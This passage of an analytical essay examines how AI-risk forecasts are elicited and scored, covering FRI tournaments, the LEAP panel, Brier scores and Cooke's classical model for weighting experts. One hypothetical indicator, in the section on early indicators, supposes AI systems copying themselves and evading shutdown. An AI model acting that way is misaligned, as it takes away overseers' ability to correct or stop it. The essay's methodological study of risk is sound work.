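Published shares normally leave out people who didn't answer, and the share is correct if those people resemble the ones who did. If they don't, the true share of Europeans and North Americans could be anywhere from 61% to 84%. Experts could also answer "don't know" when rating vulnerability, so a sector's median may be based on fewer people than the number who rated the risk.

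The question about top concerns is also missing some answers, though this is less obvious. Saeri and colleagues report that 26.8% of experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation, 22.1% chose disinformation, and 21.6% chose each of the next two risks. The 21.6% can't be a share of 272 people, because 58 would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. All five percentages fit a total of 213 answers, with 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 experts choosing the risks. That total is one fewer than the 214 experts who completed all three rounds.

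If every expert picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would be picked by 12.5% of them on average. The shares average 12.5% across the 24 risks whenever everyone picks three, even if the whole panel thinks AI is perfectly safe. The question can therefore show which risks worry experts more than others, but not whether any risk worries them very much.

Of the 213 experts, 26.8% put the leading risk, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three, which is a little over twice the chance level. If all 213 had chosen at random, the leading risk would typically have received about 17%, so the experts' extra concern about weapons and cyberattacks is real. Even so, almost three-quarters of them left it out of their top three, and IDM fairly says that the experts "scattered rather than agreed". Only four people separate second place from fifth, so the order of those risks could easily change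 in another sample of 213 experts.

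## How well calibrated are the panels that AI safety assessments rely on?

Nobody can score the 272-expert panel's probabilities yet, because they cover the period up to 2030. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which since 2022 has asked specialists and superforecasters questions about what will happen in AI by specific dates, and has begun to check their answers. Both groups have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It is much harder to tell whether they overestimate or underestimate the harm AI will cause.

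### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in particular risks, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

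The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The 3% is the AI experts' figure, but Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that the tournament's forecasters estimated roughly 3%.

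*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. People who trust each other's evidence and reasoning should move closer together after sharing them. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. This is only weak evidence of bias, because the same pattern would appear if those people sincerely believed that the danger will come late.

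### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three of them concerned tests of language models: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long passages (QuALITY). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

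| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each column as one person's forecasts, the average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

These scores are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they look, because all four questions concern one technology and are not separate tests. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If all four depended on how fast language models improved, the chance could be as high as each group's lowest forecast, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Each group may have made one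 mistake about the speed of progress and repeated it in every answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that some experts see the misses since 2022 as one big correlated failure. Others think that forecasters' usual method, starting from historical rates and adjusting a little, works badly for AI.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, though perhaps not because they understood it better. On climate technology, they did worse:

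| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were closer to the truth for AI but further from it for climate technology. General optimism about one's own field would produce the same pattern.

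Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

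The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, anyone who quotes a panel's forecast of next year's fraud losses should show the existing trend beside it.

### A panel that answers every month

In 2025, the institute began surveying AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of the panel's questions resolve within a year, so mistakes show up sooner.

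In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score any AI would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

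The forecast was clearly too low, but the 33% is a rough measurement. A reader pointed out below the article that the test set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, because the test's problems change over time.

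A median also doesn't show how surprised the panelists should have been by a result. LEAP's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to each panelist's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between panelists. To judge calibration, researchers need to know how often results fall outside the ranges that panelists gave, which a list of missed medians doesn't show.

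The second example concerns the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A "time horizon" of three hours therefore describes the task's difficulty, and the AI may finish it much faster.

In April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert on the panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That was most of the increase the experts had expected by December, and it came in under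 three weeks.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December would mean a doubling about every seven months. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast six hours. He says his earlier forecasts were too slow because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The panel's median may reflect the same compromise a year later. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter whose author works at METR, similarly reports that her mid-January forecasts about software engineering already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

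Todd also compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and some of them were informal. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming, so their success in this period doesn't show that they would have predicted slow progress.

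The institute can also look for mistakes before outcomes are known, by checking whether panelists keep revising their forecasts in the same direction. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A long run of such increases would suggest that the panel is reacting too slowly, because a forecaster who expects to revise upwards next year should do it now. A single increase is not a fault, since it may reflect unexpected news.

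### AI and biological risk

A forecast of harm can also become outdated if it underestimates AI's abilities. For *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025), 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them didn't expect AI models to do this until after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025. By the panel's reasoning, the yearly risk may therefore already have been five times the first estimate. The experts also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards on AI models could bring the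 risk back down to about 0.4%.

This result could justify acting sooner, but the 1.5% may not apply to o3. The experts probably imagined a model from the 2030s, which would be better than o3 at planning, using laboratory software and much else an attacker needs. If they had known that a model would match the virologists in 2025, they might have concluded that the test was a poor guide to danger. The researchers could find out by asking them again. Waiting to see whether such an epidemic happens would take far longer, because even with a yearly risk of 1.5%, there is a 93% chance of none in five years.

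### Accuracy on progress and accuracy on harm

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and they also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between individual participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. This result gives no reason to favour the experts' probabilities of catastrophe over the superforecasters', or the reverse. The test could have missed a modest link, though, because thirty-eight questions from several fields give only a rough measure of anyone's skill.

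The structure of a forecast shows why the two kinds of accuracy can come apart. If R stands for rapid AI progress and C for a catastrophe caused by AI, then

P(C) = P(R) × P(C if R) + P(not R) × P(C if not R)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's estimates of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050. The median expert gave 5% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow. An expert who accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and counts all other outcomes as slow progress should put the overall chance at 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%.

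If progress turns out to be rapid and the 5% is right, her 1.8% was too low. But if the correct figure under rapid progress is 0.5%, her 1.8% was more than three times the correct figure, even though she underestimated progress. Results on programming tests help to check P(R) but not the 5%.

Few forecasts of AI's wider effects can be checked yet, but their record differs from that of forecasts about capabilities. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none has appeared, although AI improved faster than they expected. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021. The technical predictions mostly came true, and the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. How much harm AI does will depend on laws, police forces and criminals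 as well as on technology. Experts can therefore underestimate how fast capabilities will improve and still overestimate the risk of catastrophe, though the record doesn't rule out that they underestimate both.

Comparing panels is an indirect check on their calibration. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The 272-expert panel gave a higher chance, 21.5%, of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Its financial threshold was the same, but its death threshold was more than a million.

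This is odd, because far fewer deaths are enough to meet LEAP's definition, which also covers any use of AI. The difference probably arises partly because the 21.5% is a mean, while LEAP reports medians. The 272 experts could also count intangible harms, and some added up many small losses. Even so, two panels of specialists surveyed within a year of each other gave very different figures for the risk of an AI disaster by about 2030.

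### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers should not rely on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that there are no similar past cases to calculate from, as insurers do, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no way to show that anyone is skilled at judging unique or very rare events. A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of that skill, because a forecaster can do well on common events and still exaggerate tiny risks.

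Outcomes are a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters. If 100 unrelated disasters each have a 3% chance of happening, there is about a 5% chance that none will. So even if forecasters gave each one 3% and none happened, that would barely be enough to show that the forecasts were too high. For extinction, there is only one case. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will have one of about 0.00001. That difference is negligible compared with the errors people make on ordinary questions.

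One reply is that this argument undermines low estimates too. A government that takes no precautions because nobody can justify 3% is assuming a figure near zero, which nobody can justify either. This is partly right, but the same reasoning would justify preparing for any danger whose probability nobody can estimate, such as an alien invasion.

A more practical reply is that some decisions don't require an accurate probability. Consider a safeguard that would reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth:

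| Cost of the safeguard | Worth paying if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 10% |

Most of the estimates in this dispute would justify the first safeguard, but whether the second is justified depends on which panel the government believes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so the two sides are closer on this point than the title of their essay suggests.

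Their objection is also weaker for events that are less extreme or due sooner. The 272 experts' forecasts will get a partial test in 2030, but it may not settle much, because the verdict depends on how the risks are related. If none of the 18 catastrophes to which the panel gave at least a 10% chance has happened by then, the panel's figures will have given that outcome a 15% chance if the risks are independent and a 90% chance if they coincide. The outcome would therefore favor someone who had been certain that nothing would happen over the panel by a factor of nearly 7 in the first case, but only 1.1 in the second.

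### Ways to learn something before 2100

Some of the tournament's designers had agreed with part of the sceptics' case before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have since tried several partial substitutes.

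One way to check long-range forecasts is to look for early indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The "concerned" group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the "skeptical" group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

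If an indicator's presence would raise a forecast, its absence must lower it. Suppose a sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems will learn to copy themselves and evade shutdown by 2030. If this would raise his forecast to 1%, its absence must lower his forecast to about 0.02%, because 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.02% is roughly 0.12%. If he says that its absence would change nothing, his estimates are inconsistent, and the organisers can tell him so immediately.

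The groups expected one of their best indicators to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20, so most of their disagreement will probably remain in 2030. They were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Their medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

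Researchers can also ask conditional questions, as the biological-risk study did. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions occurs, a government already has a forecast of what follows, made before anyone had a reason to play the event down.

But researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and they may not know that until long after the outcome. LEAP's median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 loss figure will be available years before anyone knows how fast AI progressed through 2030, and so which forecast to score.

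A conditional forecast also doesn't measure cause and effect, as Astral Codex Ten illustrates with elections. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy after its victory doesn't mean that its policies would cause one. LEAP's experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher in the world with rapid AI progress. Some of that difference could come from other things they associate with such a world, such as weaker regulation or more business done online.

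A third method rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers give two teams the same question, and each member earns more the closer she gets to predicting the other team's median forecast. She doesn't have to wait until 2100 for her reward. If she expects the other team to work hard and reason well, her best guess at its answer should be close to her best guess at the truth. In an experiment that Karger and colleagues published in 2021, forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy itself.

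However, the method can't detect a mistake that both teams share. A superforecaster in 2022 who rightly thought AI had a 60% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 would have earned more by answering 2.3% if she expected the other superforecasters to say that. Popular opinions about AI could become self-confirming in the same way.

LEAP uses the panel's later opinion to resolve some questions. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives a vague question a definite answer, but such questions are easy to misread. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. If every panelist is certain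 that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer is 23%, but nobody has given rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute corrected the mistake after readers objected, according to comments below its *Introducing LEAP*.

AI models offer a second opinion that is cheap to update. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. Here it is beside the LEAP experts' estimates of the same kind of catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity because of AI:

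| By | Four AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test in July 2026, which is a reason to take the first column seriously. But that test can't include events decades away. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. It also reports that a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

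In fields where outcomes are known sooner, researchers can measure a panel's bias and correct for it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports political experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for their measured pessimism. LEAP's short-term questions might eventually support a similar correction for forecasts of AI progress, but researchers have no outcomes from which to calculate one for catastrophes.

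### What it would take to score a vulnerability rating

None of these methods can score a rating of 4 out of 5 for banking, because "highly vulnerable" doesn't specify an outcome to compare it with. Organisers could tie the rating to a published statistic, such as the FBI's yearly total of reported losses from cyber-enabled crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025 and which LEAP's panelists already forecast. But total losses also depend on how often criminals attack, so they could double because there were twice as many attacks, even if the targets were no more vulnerable than before.

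A better question for the banking regulator would be: "Of the attempts to steal more than $100,000 by impersonating a customer on the telephone that banks report in 2027, what share will succeed?" The regulator could define the five levels like this:

| Rating | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1, not at all vulnerable | Under 1% |
| 2, minimally | 1% to under 5% |
| 3, moderately | 5% to under 15% |
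| 4, highly | 15% to under 30% |
| 5, extremely | 30% or more |

Each expert spreads 100 points over the levels. The regulator can then use the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that penalises an answer more the further it is from the right level:

(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)² + (F₄ − O₄)²

Here Fₖ is the probability the expert gave to level k or below, and Oₖ is 1 if the result is at level k or below and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0.

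Suppose that 12% of the attempts succeed, which is level 3. Anna put 10 points on level 2, 30 on level 3, 50 on level 4 and 10 on level 5, so her score is 0² + 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.38. Ben put 10 points on level 3, 40 on level 4 and 50 on level 5, so his score is 1.06. A blind guess that put 20 points on every level would have scored 0.40, so Anna did only slightly better than a blind guess, and Ben did much worse.

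The question covers only one way of stealing from a bank, and it leaves out how much a successful theft harms the bank. A second question, about losses as a share of profit, could measure that harm. The regulator would also need to decide in advance how to treat doubtful cases, such as a payment that the bank recovers a week later. LEAP's organisers faced such a case in June 2026. They had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

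## Should experts who have proved accurate count for more?

Most of the pooled figures so far weight every expert equally. Organisers who know which experts are reliable could give those experts more weight. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed with colleagues in the late 1980s. Experts answer test questions as well as the real ones, and those who do better on the test get more weight. In several dozen studies, the model has usually scored better than equal weights. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses it with a human panel on AI risks.

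### How the classical model works

The organisers ask experts about the quantities they want to know. They also ask seed questions, which are about other quantities in the same field whose values the organisers know or soon will. For every question, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three values therefore create four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

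Suppose that the banking regulator gives an expert called Dana ten seed questions about fraud and AI progress. Once the answers are in, the regulator counts how many fell into each of her intervals. In the table, p is the probability of an interval and s is the share of true values that fell into it:

| Interval | Expected | Observed | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
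| From her 5% to her 50% value | 4.5 | 3 | −0.122 |
| From her 50% to her 95% value | 4.5 | 4 | −0.047 |
| Above her 95% value | 0.5 | 3 | 0.538 |

The last column adds up to 0.369, which measures how far Dana's results diverge from 5/45/45/5. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, multiplies this divergence by twice the number of seed questions, which for Dana gives 2 × 10 × 0.369 = 7.38. Dana's calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large, which is about 0.06.

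If Dana were perfectly calibrated and the ten results were independent, she would do at least this badly about 6% of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 6% chance that she is well calibrated. With so few questions, the chi-square distribution is only an approximation.

Dana's colleague Erik has one true value in his lowest interval, four in the second, five in the third and none in the highest, so he scores 0.68. If six of the ten true values had been above Dana's 95% value and two in each middle interval, she would have scored about 0.00003.

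An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For one question it is the sum, over the four intervals, of

p × ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the question's whole range that the interval covers. The whole range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, widened if necessary to include the truth, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end. If it runs from 0 to 100 and Erik answers 20, 40 and 60, his information score is 0.56. If Dana answers 30, 40 and 50, hers is 1.15. The organisers average these scores over the seed questions.

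An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If Dana and Erik's averages match the figures above, the products are 0.07 for Dana and 0.38 for Erik, which gives her 16% of the weight and him 84%. The organisers then take the weighted average of the experts' distributions. They choose the cut-off that makes this average score best on the seed questions. A cut-off of 0.1 would give Erik all the weight.

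Cooke includes a cut-off so that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. In practice, calibration affects the score far more than information does, because calibration can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information rarely differs by more than a factor of a few.

### Does it beat equal weights?

Organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so researchers test the classical model on the seed questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. When they used the same seed questions to calculate the weights and judge the results, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies.

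Testing performance weights on the questions used to set them gives them an advantage, because the organisers chose the weights to do well on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier tests for this, and for judging the results by the formula that had set the weights, the product of calibration and information.

Colson and Cooke therefore also calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen only about 0.1% of the time. The combined score with performance weights was typically 1.4 times the score with equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the weights were tested on the same questions used to calculate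 them. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of them, and their score was typically 1.6 times that of equal weights.

This separate test addresses the first half of the criticism but not the second, because it still multiplies the two scores. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights had the higher combined score because they gave much narrower ranges. The loss of calibration is small, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. An organisation that worries more about ranges that miss the true value than about wide ranges could reasonably choose equal weights.

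The evidence on single best estimates doesn't depend on that formula. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as using performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Weighting the experts by performance reduces the typical error by only about another 12%.

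An elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' median estimates averaged 533, but combining their full probability distributions gave medians close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by accuracy. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors include so many extreme values that a plain average may not stabilize as more estimates are added.

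Even if performance weights do better than equal weights across many studies, they may not do better in a particular study. In a study of surgical procedures that Colson and Cooke call "San Diego", performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.36 on the questions used to set the weights. On the held-back questions, performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights.

### The dispute over how to test it

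Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first asked how the model would do on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%, which is correct. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Likewise, when the tester removes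 a head, the pooled chance of heads falls to 32%.

The example is less convincing than it looks because it starts with equal numbers of heads and tails, which a fair coin gives in only about a quarter of sets of ten tosses. In the other sets, the weights already favour one expert heavily before anyone removes a toss, so the pool would predict the next toss badly. A stronger reply to Clemen is that later tests covered many more studies and held back several questions at a time.

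Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and recalculated the scores. If luck explained who did well, the shuffled panels would contain experts as good and as bad as those in the real ones, but they didn't. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below one in a million. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others across the seed questions, but the result doesn't show that they are also better on the questions of interest.

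### Ten questions are not many

*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that organisers typically use 8 to 15 seed questions and that adding more makes no significant difference to the weights. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, notes that more questions do give better estimates of each expert's calibration and information. Colson and Cooke found no link between the number of seed questions and the size of the advantage that performance-based weights have over equal weights, but found that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

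Two equally good experts can also receive very different weights by chance. A perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to get a calibration score of 0.1 as 0.9. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges and their scores are independent, one will receive at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time. The calibration score is poor at ranking good experts but good at identifying very bad ones. Bad experts are common, and *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

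A newer criticism, which matters more for AI, is that the calibration score assumes the seed results are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that organisers often ask about the same indicator in several regions or periods, so one unexpected event can push many of the true values in the same direction. In his simulations, a test using the usual score should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts but rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

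Dana's three surprises could have had one cause, such as a new AI model that was much better than anyone expected. If her ten questions counted as six independent ones, the multiplier would fall from 20 to 12. Dana's calibration score would then rise from 0.06 to 0.22 and Erik's from 0.68 to 0.83, and Dana's share of the weight would rise from 16% to 35%.

More questions of the same kind would help only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent ones. This is a serious problem for seed questions about AI benchmarks, since one advance can raise scores on many benchmarks together. Calleo's correction requires estimating the dependence between questions, and he finds that conclusions about individual experts change with how the analyst models it.

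### When two people decide the answer

The model often gives one or two experts nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and then estimated various patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Only two participants, both surgical residents, scored above 0.05 for calibration, and together they received 93% of the weight. The pooled risks for the different patients ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights.

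Defenders can reply that the method is meant to find the best experts. In Cooke and colleagues' tests, its combined score was typically twice that of equal weights in studies where one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times in the others. Cooke adds that experts with zero weight aren't "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they contribute, and organisers can check how much the result changes when they remove an expert.

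This reply works better for hip fractures than for AI catastrophes. Surgeons' seed questions and real questions can both be about the kinds of patients they already treat. Experts on AI hold rival theories, and ten questions about next year can't show which one is right. If all the weight goes to one expert whose theory is wrong, the pooled answer won't show that others disagreed.

### What could serve as a seed question for AI?

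A good seed question resembles the question of interest. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes seed questions as closely related to what the organisers want to know. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator used questions about past changes in food prices to weight experts' forecasts of future changes. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains that, ideally, the answer is not yet known but soon will be. Experts then can't have looked it up or remembered it.

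Some AI risks offer better material than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident data, including breach reports and the CVE database, a public list of known software flaws. Experts on biological attacks have far less. Possible seed questions include the following:

| Question of interest | Possible seed question | What the seed question doesn't test |
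|---|---|---|
| Bank losses from AI-assisted fraud in 2030 | Losses that banks report next quarter | How criminals will use much better AI |
| Damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks | Number of serious flaws added to the CVE database next quarter | How many of them attackers will exploit |
| Chance that AI helps someone cause an epidemic | Next AI model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | Whether a high score helps an attacker |

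The seed question is closest to the target in the first row and furthest from it in the last, where a good score would mainly show that an expert understands AI progress. Short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risks in the 2022 tournament, so weighting experts by it might not have changed the pooled risk estimate much. The subject of the seed questions can also affect which experts get more weight. In that tournament, questions on AI benchmarks would probably have favoured the specialists, and questions on climate technology the superforecasters. An organiser should therefore choose the seed questions before seeing anyone's answers to the target questions.

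Studies of AI risk have not yet weighted experts by proven accuracy. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measured how closely each expert followed the panel's consensus, and acknowledged that all the experts might be far from the true value. The researchers still found some mistakes without knowing the true answers. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline figure in the briefing, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure, and another gave identical answers for AI systems of very different ability. Such checks can identify careless answers but can't show which of two careful experts is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

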